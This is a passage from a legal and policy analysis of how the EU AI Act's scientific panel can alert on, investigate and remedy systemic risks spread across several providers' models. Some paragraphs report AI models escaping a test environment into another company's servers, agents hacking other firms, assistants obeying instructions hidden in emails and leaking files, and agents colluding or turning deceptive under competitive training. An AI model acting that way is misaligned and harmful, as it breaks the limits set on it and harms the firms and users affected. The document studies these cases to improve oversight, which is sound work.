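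The kinds can also overlap. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that agents working together can develop correlated errors and converging preferences, so interaction may make models more alike. The interventions tested in the study did not prevent this.

### Harm that builds up

The evidence for accumulation is mostly theory and analogy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how disruptions from several AI systems could gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such risks to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions made individually reasonable choices that together threatened the whole system.

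Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism at a small scale. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it the same factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly five points per rewrite. An editor might accept a loss of that size once. The experiment used one company's model throughout, but on the web successive versions could come from different companies' models, and no provider would then be responsible for the total loss.

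Accumulation is difficult to measure outside a laboratory. In the courts example, researchers would need the number of appeals from each company's users and an estimate of how many people would have appealed anyway.

### Competition between companies

Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to three because a rival is about to release a new model. The pressure exists only because at least two companies are competing. One company can refuse to hurry, but it may lose customers, and its rivals will still race each other. By the two questions, competitive pressure resembles an ecosystem risk.

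Competition is a cause of risk, not a property of any model. If one rushed model helps attackers, that model alone poses the danger, and its provider could have prevented it by testing for longer. If several rushed models have the same untested weakness, they have a shared fault. If companies save time by training on the same cheap data, they may create a common dependence. It is clearer to classify the resulting danger under one of the four kinds and mention competition as a reason it may return after a fix.

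Competition can also affect a model's traits. Hammond and colleagues warn that training agents against one another may favour aggression or deception, which a tester can look for in a single model. They distinguish these selection pressures from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting the successful strategies. The groups differed in how much they cooperated, and Claude's stayed consistently cooperative. The same pressure can have different effects on different companies' models, which is another reason not to treat the pressure itself as the risk.

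### How much comes down to single models or poor deployment

Some apparent ecosystem risks have a simple remedy. In the clinic scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The instructions told agents not to put off urgent patients with alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on what other callers told them, and to book before ending the call. For group orders and bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with a software check that made agents read their messages before confirming. Opus 5 teams respected the user's request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the check.

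The models stayed the same, so much of the problem lay in how the researchers had set up the teams. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists similar weaknesses in agents that work across organisations. The agents pass on tasks in loosely worded text, nobody checks the final result against what the user wanted, and nobody confirms an agent's authority when it delegates work. The businesses that deploy the agents can correct much of this without changing the models.

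These remedies are easiest to apply when someone controls the whole setting. A clinic can set rules for every agent that uses its calendar, but nobody can give instructions to both the hospital's agent and the wholesaler's. Paliskara and colleagues similarly note that systems that arise on their own may not have a team lead. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that common standards can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives. Even where a standard would help, several companies would have to adopt it.

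One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. This is convincing for some dangers, such as a model that can break into power grids. That model is dangerous alone and probably more so in a group, and a warning about it would cover most of the problem. But the description does not fit the driving experiment, where neither model had a dangerous ability for the other to amplify.

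Critics also question how harmful common dependence is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the usual objections to having one algorithm make all the decisions in a field such as hiring or lending are weaker than they seem. It gives reasons to doubt that a single algorithm shuts more people out, though it accepts that several algorithms bring in more information if each is as good as the single one. Some results from Kim and colleagues' simulated job market also support the critics. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better if all firms used the same model. These arguments are about routine decisions, however, and are little help in assessing a sudden shock such as a wave of selling.

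*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether this similarity lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than the models. If that holds in real markets, market designers could do more about common dependence than any model provider.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by two EU advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. Its abstract mentions "individual and systemic risks" together but does not state whether systemic risks reduce to faults in single models. It recommends continuous monitoring, independent evaluations and incident reporting, which would be useful either way.

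Researchers could settle some of the dispute by running the clinic scenarios with one company's agents, then another's, then a mixture, using the same instructions each time. If the single-company teams failed as often as the mixed ones, each provider could find the problem by testing its own model, but if only the mixed teams failed, no provider would find it that way.

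## Whether an alert may concern more than one model

Suppose the scientific panel has evidence that the hospital's and the wholesaler's ordering agents could together cause a medicine shortage, although neither company's model would do so alone. Article 90 does not make clear whether the panel may send an alert about this.

Article 90 can be read narrowly, so that an alert must concern a risk that one model poses by itself, or broadly, so that it may also concern a risk that several models pose together. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the article has applied only since August 2026. Published commentary mostly criticises the Act's definition of systemic risk, not its rules on alerts. The arguments about alerts therefore rest largely on the Act's wording, context and purpose, which the EU's Court of Justice normally considers together.

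### The case for the narrow reading

Four features of the text support the narrow reading:

- **The singular.** Article 90 allows an alert when "a general-purpose AI model poses" a risk. Recital 163 also uses the singular.
- **Concreteness.** The risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", which is hard to show if it depends on what other companies' models do.
- **The contact point.** The alert must give the contact point of "the provider", as if there were only one.
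- **Capabilities.** Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and according to Recital 111 such risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A danger that comes from combining ordinary models seems to fall outside this.

The enforcement powers fit the same pattern, since Articles 91 and 92 refer throughout to "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

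In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh also think the Act's definition is narrow, and they consider this a mistake. EU financial law starts from disruption of the whole financial system, whereas the AI Act starts from the capabilities of the most advanced models. They therefore list interactions between agents among the dangers that the current definitions miss. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly finds no instrument that requires risk classification for systems whose parts each comply with the rules but cause harm together, with responsibility spread over several providers.

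### How far the broad reading can answer it

The singular is weak evidence that an alert may concern only one model, because legal texts often use the singular for convenience. Article 68(3) uses the plural when it gives the panel the task of alerting the AI Office to "possible systemic risks at Union level of general-purpose AI models". Article 92 also uses the plural where it mentions investigations that follow an alert. It would be strange if the panel could not name three models with the same fault in one alert.

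The verb "poses" in Article 90 is a bigger problem, because it seems to fit neither model in the hospital example. It does fit when three assistants each leak files, since each one then poses a risk.

The best answer is that a model's risk always depends on its surroundings. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and both depend on which other models are already in use. One can therefore measure a model's contribution by keeping everything else as it is and removing only that model:

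contribution of one model = risk with all the models − risk without that model

If the yearly chance of a serious medicine shortage is 6% with both agents in use and 1% if either is missing, removing either the hospital's or the wholesaler's model lowers the chance by five percentage points. Each model therefore poses a substantial risk under existing circumstances. The two contributions add up to more than the total increase of five points because the increase occurs only when both models are in use. In the courts example, by contrast, removing one assistant eliminates only an eighth of the extra appeals.

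An alert isn't an accusation that anyone has broken the law, and the AI Office can consider a rival's contribution to the risk when it decides what to do. These points address a concern that a provider might raise, that an alert covering more than one model makes it answerable for a rival's design choices.

The requirement of a concrete risk does not limit the number of models, because it concerns how well the panel can describe the danger. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a stock market crash in which one sell order set off reactions between trading programs and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion, although no individual program malfunctioned. A risk like that is concrete if the panel can name the models, the trigger and the likely losses. Most experiments on interacting agents have used one company's models at a time, so the panel may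 find it harder to prove a risk that spans providers than to argue that Article 90 covers it.

The contact point requirement is the weakest support for the narrow reading. Article 90(3) lists what an alert must contain "at least", so the panel can add contact points for other providers. It would also be odd for a rule about the contents of an alert to limit which dangers an alert may cover.

The link to capabilities is harder to answer. Hacker and his co-authors distinguish three meanings of "specific":

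- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models pose the same categories of risk.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models have it too.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the version based on the level of risk best fits the Act. This version does not in itself exclude joint risks, but the panel would have to show that a group of advanced models is significantly more dangerous than a group of older ones. It could not show this for the kind of price coordination seen at German petrol stations, where much simpler software was enough.

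The definition also requires that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain". This gives the broad reading only limited support, because the hospital's and the wholesaler's agents belong to two separate value chains. The phrase fits better when one product combines several companies' models.

### Recital 110, Article 68 and the Code of Practice

Recital 110 begins with "general-purpose AI models could pose systemic risks", which uses Article 90's verb, "pose", with a plural subject. It also mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use", but its examples are controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure, so "interaction" may mean interaction with machines rather than with other companies' models.

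The recital's reference to a "chain reaction" is similarly ambiguous, because a single model could start one by shutting down a power station. The passage addresses how far harm spreads, but it does not establish that the harm may come from several models together. The most useful part for the panel is the list of what influences systemic risk, which includes a model's autonomy, its access to tools and "other factors". This list supports judging a model in its actual surroundings.

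Article 68(3) offers less support than its loose wording suggests. Recital 115 also uses the phrase "possible systemic risks" for the risks that providers must assess, so "possible" seems to refer to uncertainty about a risk, not the number of companies involved. Article 68(3) also requires the panel to give its alerts "in accordance with Article 90", so the original problem remains.

The clearest references to several models are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter's Appendix 1 describes what providers should consider when they identify systemic risks. The characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk include "compounding or cascading", which means that the risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". The sources of risk include "'colluding' with other AI models/systems",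 "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

The appendix therefore includes interaction and cascades, but only within each provider's own assessment. Under the Code, signatories identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model", and the essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions of Article 3(65), do not include cascading. But the glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that may produce it "alone or in combination with other factors", which fits the idea that a model can pose a risk by contributing to it. The Code cannot change the Act, but a signatory would find it hard to argue that interactions with other models are irrelevant to its own model's risk.

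In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission also asked for specialists in emergent systemic risks, including "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". It evidently expected the panel to study such risks, although it may have wanted advice rather than alerts.

One alert can probably cover several models if each is dangerous on its own. The panel also has a reasonable case for an alert about a model if a joint danger would largely disappear without it. The Act gives much weaker support for an alert about a model that adds only a small share of the danger.

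### What each reading means for the four kinds of risk

| Kind | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | Yes, for every model whose fault creates a serious risk | Yes, and one alert can cover all the models |
| Interaction | No, if the danger needs another company's model | Yes, if the panel can identify the models and how they cause harm together |
| Accumulation | No, if each model's share is harmless | Possibly, but often not as a systemic risk |
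| Common dependence | No, unless one model's failure would be serious by itself | Yes, if the panel can show that the models are likely to fail together |

For a shared fault, the choice of reading affects only the paperwork. The panel can send an alert about the leaking assistants either way.

When a risk arises from models interacting, the reading the panel needs depends on test results. If an ordering agent gets into a harmful loop with copies of itself as well as with the wholesaler's model, its model poses the risk on its own, and even the narrow reading allows an alert. If the loop occurs only with the wholesaler's model, the panel needs the broad reading to issue an alert.

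Any second model named in an alert must also be a general-purpose model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) calls the Act ambiguous on whether biological models such as ESM3 qualify. For example, a chatbot might be able to use a biological model to design a dangerous protein. If the biological model falls outside the definition, the panel can name only the chatbot's model in an alert and must treat the biological model as a tool.

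Risks that accumulate across models fit the alert provisions worst. Even if the broad reading lets the panel add up the effects of eight assistants on the courts, the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, because older models can also draft appeals. The panel could rely on the fact that the risk ground omits the word "systemic", but the same difficulty would arise once the AI Office wanted to order mitigation.

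Common dependence is more likely to meet the definition. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues, more capable models behaved more alike. If that also holds for banks' advice assistants, the danger of simultaneous selling grows with capability, as the definition requires. The danger of an outage in a shared data centre does not, because an outage would stop weak and strong models alike.

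### Ways round the limit

The panel could send parallel alerts, one for each model. This works well for a shared fault, and each alert can mention the others under "any other information" that the panel considers relevant. But each alert needs its own majority, and the AI Office can ask questions about one while it closes another, because the regulation does not require it to handle related alerts together. Parallel alerts also do not work for an ecosystem risk. If eight models each contribute a share that is harmless alone, none of the eight alerts would identify a dangerous model.

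The panel could also issue an alert about one model's contribution to a wider danger and describe the other models as part of its surroundings. In the hospital example, it could pick the model that can most easily break the loop. This would be less fair, because one company would face an investigation into a problem it shares with a rival. It might also draw the AI Office's attention away from the rival's model. Where the danger accumulates across models, one model's contribution would usually be too small to justify an alert.

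A panel opinion is not bound by the wording of Article 90. The tasks listed in Article 68(3) are only examples of how the panel advises the AI Office, so an opinion can describe a danger that is not specific to one model. An opinion can also reach companies directly. When signatories of the European Commission's Code list the risks their models could pose, Measure 2.1 requires them to take account of relevant information that the panel gives them or publishes. An opinion about emergency calls, for example, could put the same danger on every signatory's list.

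However, the AI Office would have no deadline for responding to an opinion. An opinion also lacks the status of an alert under Article 92, which names alerts as a reason to investigate systemic risks. Providers that have not signed the Code could ignore an opinion unless the AI Office acted.

Under Article 7(5) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the panel can question several companies together in thematic hearings. In the hospital example, it could invite both model providers, the hospital and the wholesaler, and ask how their agents respond to each other. None of them would have to attend or answer questions, and companies may be reluctant to discuss weaknesses when the conclusions will be public. The secretariat may also have some control over whether a hearing takes place, since the Commission's call for experts describes hearings as held "in agreement with" the secretariat.

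A hearing produces evidence but no formal warning, so it is most useful at the start. The panel could then publish an opinion on the danger the models pose together and send alerts about any that contribute heavily to it. This would take longer than sending one alert about the whole problem, but it would make it harder for the AI Office to reject the warning on a technicality.

### Four models and one intolerable risk

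Even if the AI Office accepted an alert about several models, it would have to act against their providers one by one. That would be hardest when no single provider causes much of the harm.

Suppose four companies offer phone assistants that call the emergency number 112 whenever a user sounds seriously ill. Each assistant increases the number of calls in the Union by 5%, for a total of 20%, but dispatch centres can handle an increase of only 10%. Beyond that, people with heart attacks wait too long for an ambulance. Only the most advanced models can hold these conversations reliably, and all four models are in the systemic-risk class. Each provider has checked that its own 5% increase is harmless, and none has broken any rule.

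The Commission can gather the facts fairly easily. It can question each provider, evaluate each model and combine the results, which no provider could do alone.

Article 93 is more difficult to apply. Nobody has broken a rule, so a request to comply would achieve nothing. The Commission can request mitigation only if the evaluation has raised concern of "a systemic risk at Union level". This wording is more open than Article 90's because it does not require the evaluated model to be the only source of the risk. The Commission could argue that the four evaluations together justify four requests. Each provider would reply that the evaluation of its own model found only a harmless 5%.

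Article 93 requires only that restricting or withdrawing a model be "necessary and appropriate", with no such finding about systemic risk. Two general principles of EU law still apply. Proportionality means that a measure must work and must not burden the company more than necessary. Equal treatment means that the Commission must treat comparable companies alike unless it has an objective reason not to.

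| What the Commission requests | Extra calls afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One provider stops its calls | 15% | The danger remains |
| Two providers stop their calls | 10% | The danger ends, but two rivals keep the whole service |
| All four halve their calls | 10% | The danger ends if all four comply |

A request to only one provider would fail the proportionality test, because it would burden that company without solving the problem. Requests to two providers would work but would be hard to defend as equal treatment. The best of these options is four separate decisions with the same content and deadline. Article 93 neither prohibits this nor provides a procedure for it.

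The four decisions would still depend on one another. If one provider successfully challenged its decision in court and went back to 5%, the total would rise to 12.5%. A new company with a similar assistant could also raise the total to 12.5%, even if it accepted the 2.5% limit, and the Commission would have to revise all the decisions.

Providers might also struggle to defend themselves. Recital 164 gives them procedural rights from the EU's market surveillance rules where the Act's own safeguards are not enough. A provider that wanted to dispute the total of 20% would need to know its rivals' figures, which may be confidential. The Commission could give the provider a combined figure, but that would be harder to check.

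The cuts are less equal if one of the four models is outside the systemic-risk class and the Commission has not yet designated it. If that model's calls stayed at 5%, the other three models' calls would have to fall from a combined 15% to 5%, a cut of two-thirds each. Their providers could complain that they were making up for a competitor's share.

Binding commitments to limit calls might avoid some of these disputes, but each provider would benefit if the others committed first. The Commission should also collect each provider's offer separately, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals on how much of a service to supply.

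A milder remedy may be available, and proportionality requires the Commission to consider it first. The Code's examples of safety measures include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models and special communication protocols. The Commission could request that all four assistants identify themselves when they call, so that dispatch centres can put these calls in a separate queue. This would preserve the service and could work even if a fifth company joined. But it would need the dispatch centres to cooperate, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power to order them to.

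This mismatch is smaller for shared faults and for loops that one provider can break. For common dependence, the Commission would find it hard to specify which model should change and how.

### What the Commission could change itself

Article 18 of the implementing regulation already lets the panel add more specific voting procedures to its rules of procedure, in agreement with the secretariat. The panel could vote on parallel alerts together and use a common description of the danger.

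The Commission could amend the implementing regulation without changing the Act, through a procedure that involves a committee of member states. The amendment could state that one alert may cover several models and contact points, and require the AI Office to handle related alerts together. Article 68(5) allows the regulation to set the "conditions, procedures and detailed arrangements" for alerts. It probably does not allow the regulation to add a new ground for an alert, since an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act.

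The Commission can also update parts of the classification rules, including the threshold for training computation, according to a European Commission (2025) FAQ. Lowering the threshold could bring a smaller fourth model into the systemic-risk class, but would also put heavier duties on many unrelated models. The Act also lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could try to include a model's effects alongside other models, though opponents might argue that this creates a new criterion rather than updating an old one.

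The AI Office could more easily provide guidance. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that the Code recognises risks that arise only from interactions between agents but doesn't explain how providers should mitigate them. The AI Office could explain what providers should test with other companies' models and when they should use common protocols. It could also publish its view of whether Article 90 covers joint risks, which would help the panel decide whether to send an alert but would not bind a court.

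The EU legislature would have to change the Act to remove the remaining doubt. It could allow alerts where "one or more general-purpose AI models, alone or together, pose" a risk, and give the Commission an express power to coordinate requests to several providers. Hacker and his co-authors propose a related reform that would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of models subject to the heavier duties. The Act could then recognise a danger created by ordinary models without imposing Article 55 on every company that makes one. According to its FAQ, the Commission regularly assesses whether the Act needs changes and reports to the Parliament and the Council, so it could propose these amendments in those reports.

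## What information the panel can see

The evidence for a cross-provider risk is often spread over several companies' internal records. The panel cannot demand these records, but under Article 91(3) of the Act, it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if access to that information is necessary and proportionate for one of the panel's tasks.

### The route to a company's records

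Suppose the panel is preparing an opinion on assistants that obey instructions hidden in emails. It wants to know how often one company's assistant has sent files to attackers this way. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation require the following steps:

1. The rapporteur for the task writes a request that names the rapporteur and contributors and states what they need the information for.
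2. At least a third of the panel's members, 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the provider, which answers the Commission and not the panel.
5. The rapporteur declares in writing that the answers will serve only the stated purpose, and describes how the rapporteur and contributors will keep them confidential.
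6. The AI Office gives the rapporteur and contributors access through a secure channel for a limited time, which it can extend.

The threshold of 20 members is lower than the majority needed for an alert. This makes sense because members need the facts before they can decide whether to issue one.

The test of necessity is strict. The rapporteur must show that a refusal "will prevent" the panel from doing its task, and that the request covers no more detail than the task requires. On a literal reading, a rapporteur who could write a passable opinion from published research might fail the test, even if the information would improve the opinion. The case is stronger when the rapporteur wants to compare companies, since a comparison is impossible without figures from each of them.

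The AI Office can turn down the panel's request in step 3, but it must give its reasons. It can also withhold the company's answers after step 5 if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. Even if it finds the panel's request justified, Article 16 says it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to send, not that it must. The AI Office must regularly report to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so member states would at least notice if it kept refusing.

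artificialintelligenceact.eu lists requests for information among the panel's powers, but the panel really has only a right to ask.

The limits on access make risks that span several providers especially hard to detect. Suppose one rapporteur studies leaks from company A's assistant in spring, and another studies leaks from company B's in autumn. The first rapporteur's access may have expired by then, and each has promised to use the companies' answers only for their own task. They can't show each other the files, so they may never discover that the two companies had the same problem. The panel can avoid this by setting up a single task to compare the companies, but the AI Office could still approve the request for some companies and refuse it for others.

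At most three people will have read the answers. If they propose an alert, the other 57 members must vote on it without seeing the underlying files. The regulation does not specify how much the rapporteur may tell them.

### Alerts that members start themselves

Only an appointed rapporteur can request company information, and an alert might not have one. Article 7(2) of the regulation allows members to start an alert themselves but does not specify who the rapporteur would be.

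On one reading, these members must work without company information. Article 19 provides for a rapporteur once the AI Office has decided to launch a measure in response to an alert, which suggests that the alert had no rapporteur before then. The recitals also treat alerts and requests for assistance separately. An alert needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, so one could argue that members should use what they already know and leave the rest to the AI Office.

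On the other reading, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for an alert as for any other task. Alerting the AI Office is the first task listed in Article 68(3), and Article 7(2) allows a rapporteur for each task on that list. Article 7(2) also mentions alerts "or other tasks of the scientific panel", which treats an alert as a task. The pay rules also support this reading. Under Article 9, rapporteurs are paid only if the AI Office requested the task, a condition that would be unnecessary if they worked only on requested tasks. The rapporteur in Article 19 has a different job, advising the Commission on the measures that follow.

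The second reading fits the text better, but it gives members no right to a rapporteur. Article 7(2) says the Commission "may" appoint one after consulting the Chair. Article 15 refers instead to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, but this makes little difference because two Commission services run the secretariat. Members who suspect a problem therefore need the Commission's cooperation before they can ask for evidence. No one has to explain a failure to appoint a rapporteur, although the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request.

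The panel's rules of procedure could help, since they have to cover how the panel carries out its tasks. For example, they might require the secretariat to propose a rapporteur within a week if three members start work on an alert, though the secretariat would have to agree to this. Members could also work through a task that already has a rapporteur, such as one on cyber risk, if that task's stated purpose includes finding risks that might justify an alert.

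Without company information, members can still write an alert about a model that fails public tests. An alert about a pattern that appears only when someone compares several companies' records is much harder to write, because members would need those records to suspect anything.

### What the AI Office already has on file

The AI Office receives a good deal of information without the panel's help. Under the Code of Practice, signatories send it a report on each model with systemic risk, covering the risks they found, their safety measures and their reasons for releasing the model. They also report serious incidents to it.

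According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an initial incident report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Two further items are more useful for comparing companies: an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern the provider has detected, such as data on near misses. The provider can leave both until its final report, which is due up to 60 days after it resolves the incident. If the same fault affects two companies in March, the AI Office might not be able to compare the causes until summer.

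The panel does not automatically receive any of these reports. Under Article 55, they go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation gives the panel standing access to the AI Office's files.

The procedure for requests doesn't clearly cover these files either. It is written for information that the Commission obtains from a company after the panel asks for it. If the AI Office already has an incident report, the Commission would, on a literal reading, have to ask the company for it again. It would be simpler for the AI Office to share its copy under the same safeguards.

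Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, probably allows the AI Office to share its existing files with panel members. It requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, which includes panel members, to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code. Article 68(4) separately requires panel members to keep what they learn confidential. Giving a member a report for a panel task is therefore different from disclosing it to an outsider. But Article 78 only governs how people handle information and gives the panel no right to receive any. Article 17 of the regulation also tightly restricts access to new answers, and it would be odd if the AI Office could still share its existing files freely. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the Office to apply Article 17's limits to both.

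In practice, the panel has received briefings. According to the European Commission, the AI Office updated members on its first enforcement actions at their meeting on 23 November 2026, and the panel had by then contributed questions for two companies. The Commission's notice does not mention access to files. A week before that meeting, Uuk reports, the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments that included incidents, so it already prepares such summaries for its advisory bodies. Briefings are useful, but the AI Office chooses what goes into them, so the panel is unlikely to find a pattern there that the office's staff have overlooked.

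Companies also write most of the files themselves, a weakness that access would not fix. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results, among other things. If the panel compared reports from five companies, some of the differences would reflect how candid each company was.

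### Which incidents companies must report

The AI Office can only share incidents that it knows about. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
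- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents.

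Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's list. The article is therefore evidence that at least one member sees a gap in the reports the panel may depend on, although it is not a statement by the panel.

Such a gap can arise because the definition of a serious incident depends on the harm, not on what the model did. Suppose two companies' models escape from their test environments in the same way. The first model damages another firm's servers, while an engineer stops the second after ten minutes. The two escapes are equally informative about the models, but perhaps only the first company has a serious incident to report.

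According to act legal, the Code also covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", which is not among the Act's four outcomes. act legal lists the Code's deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A signatory whose model breaks into another company's servers would find it hard to argue that the cybersecurity category does not apply, but a company outside the Code could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

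It is also unclear in practice which incidents providers must report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider must report it. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers incidents in which companies' agents hacked other firms, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One possible argument is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is still testing before release.

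The Code's treatment of near misses may matter most for the panel. Companies report data on near misses as part of a report on a related serious incident. If five companies each have several near misses and no serious incident, the AI Office may receive no near-miss data from any of them.

This fits poorly with the purpose of incident reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, describes that duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". An authority needs reports of minor incidents as well as serious ones to find patterns early.

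### Why one company's figures are not enough

Suppose five companies offer AI assistants, and each expects its assistant to send confidential files to an attacker an average of 0.5 times per quarter. This quarter, it happens twice at each company.

If the incidents are independent and occur at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance that a particular company has two or more is:

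1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

A company would therefore see a quarter this bad about one time in eleven by chance alone. The chance that at least one of the five companies has such a quarter is about 38%. None of them has much reason for alarm, and neither would the panel if only one company reported to it.

Together, the companies expected 2.5 incidents in the quarter and had 10. The chance of 10 or more is only about 0.03%, or one quarter in 3,600, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Attackers may have found a trick that works on all five assistants, but no company could tell this from its own figures.

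The calculation depends on three assumptions. The incidents must be independent, the expected rates must be right, and all the companies must count the same thing. The result is much less impressive if any of these fails:

| What is different | What the panel is really looking at | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 or more incidents, with 2.5 expected | 0.03% |
| The true rate is twice as high because more people use assistants | 10 or more incidents, with 5 expected | 3% |
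| Four of the ten are near misses, which the expected rate leaves out | 6 or more incidents, with 2.5 expected | 4% |
| Every attack hits all five companies at once | 2 or more attacks, with 0.5 expected | 9% |
| Each company puts its two incidents in one report, and the panel counts reports | 5 or more reports, compared with 2.5 expected incidents | 11% |

If every attack hit all five companies, the ten incidents would come from only two attacks. They would still point to a shared fault, but they would not show that attacks had become more common.

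The pooled figure is the same however the expected incidents are divided among the companies, provided that they add up to 2.5. The comparison with a single company does depend on the division. If one popular assistant accounts for 1.5 of the expected incidents, two or more there would be quite normal, with a chance of 44%. If the other four companies expect 0.25 each, a given one of them has a less than 3% chance of two or more, so a company that had them might notice the problem without any pooling.

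The last row of the table shows a realistic problem. act legal notes that providers may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. Anyone looking for patterns must therefore count incidents, not reports. They should also decide in advance which types of incident to watch, because with 100 independent types, the chance that at least one reaches a total as unlikely as the ten leaks would be almost 3%.

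The AI Office could do this calculation without the panel, since it receives every company's reports. But its evaluation unit is small, and the panel includes specialists who may recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same fault.

### What members can learn elsewhere

Panel members can also use public information. Many companies publish documents describing a model's abilities and test results when they release it, and the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their model reports where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. These documents are a good starting point for an alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, because benchmark results are often public. They are less useful for finding a shared fault, because each company chooses its own tests and has good reasons not to publish the details of a weakness it has noticed.

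Public databases of AI incidents collect cases from news reports and volunteers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds that these databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident, and that they lack support from companies and governments. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries Wei and Heim studied also have other reporting systems.

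One of their examples shows why it helps to have several sources. American aviation authorities collect reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, mostly through one central system. Air traffic employees submitted 7% of all reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had submitted. The equivalent for AI might be the firms that build products on a model, which see failures that the model's provider does not.

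Members can also do their own research. Anyone with a subscription can send the same 200 emails containing hidden instructions to five assistants and count how many of the assistants follow them. This may be the panel's best independent source on shared faults, because the researcher chooses the test and uses the same definition for every company. However, members can test only models that outsiders can use, and they cannot look at a company's logs or find out how often real attackers succeed.

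Some of the panel's knowledge may come from members' jobs. Organisations that test models for several companies, sometimes before release, are well placed to notice when two companies' models fail in the same way. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed how to score such evaluators. The Office wants evaluators to be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

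Even an independent evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement, though. The terms vary, but a typical agreement would stop an employee from passing unpublished results to the panel without the company's permission. Suppose a member's employer has found the same weakness in two unreleased models. The member can't put the results in an alert, and without them may have few facts to offer. (The job may also create a conflict of interest.)

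The member could suggest that the panel request information about that kind of weakness from every major provider. This would get the facts to the AI Office lawfully. But a very specific request may reveal what the member knows, so the member should check the agreement first and keep the request general.

### How much wider access would help

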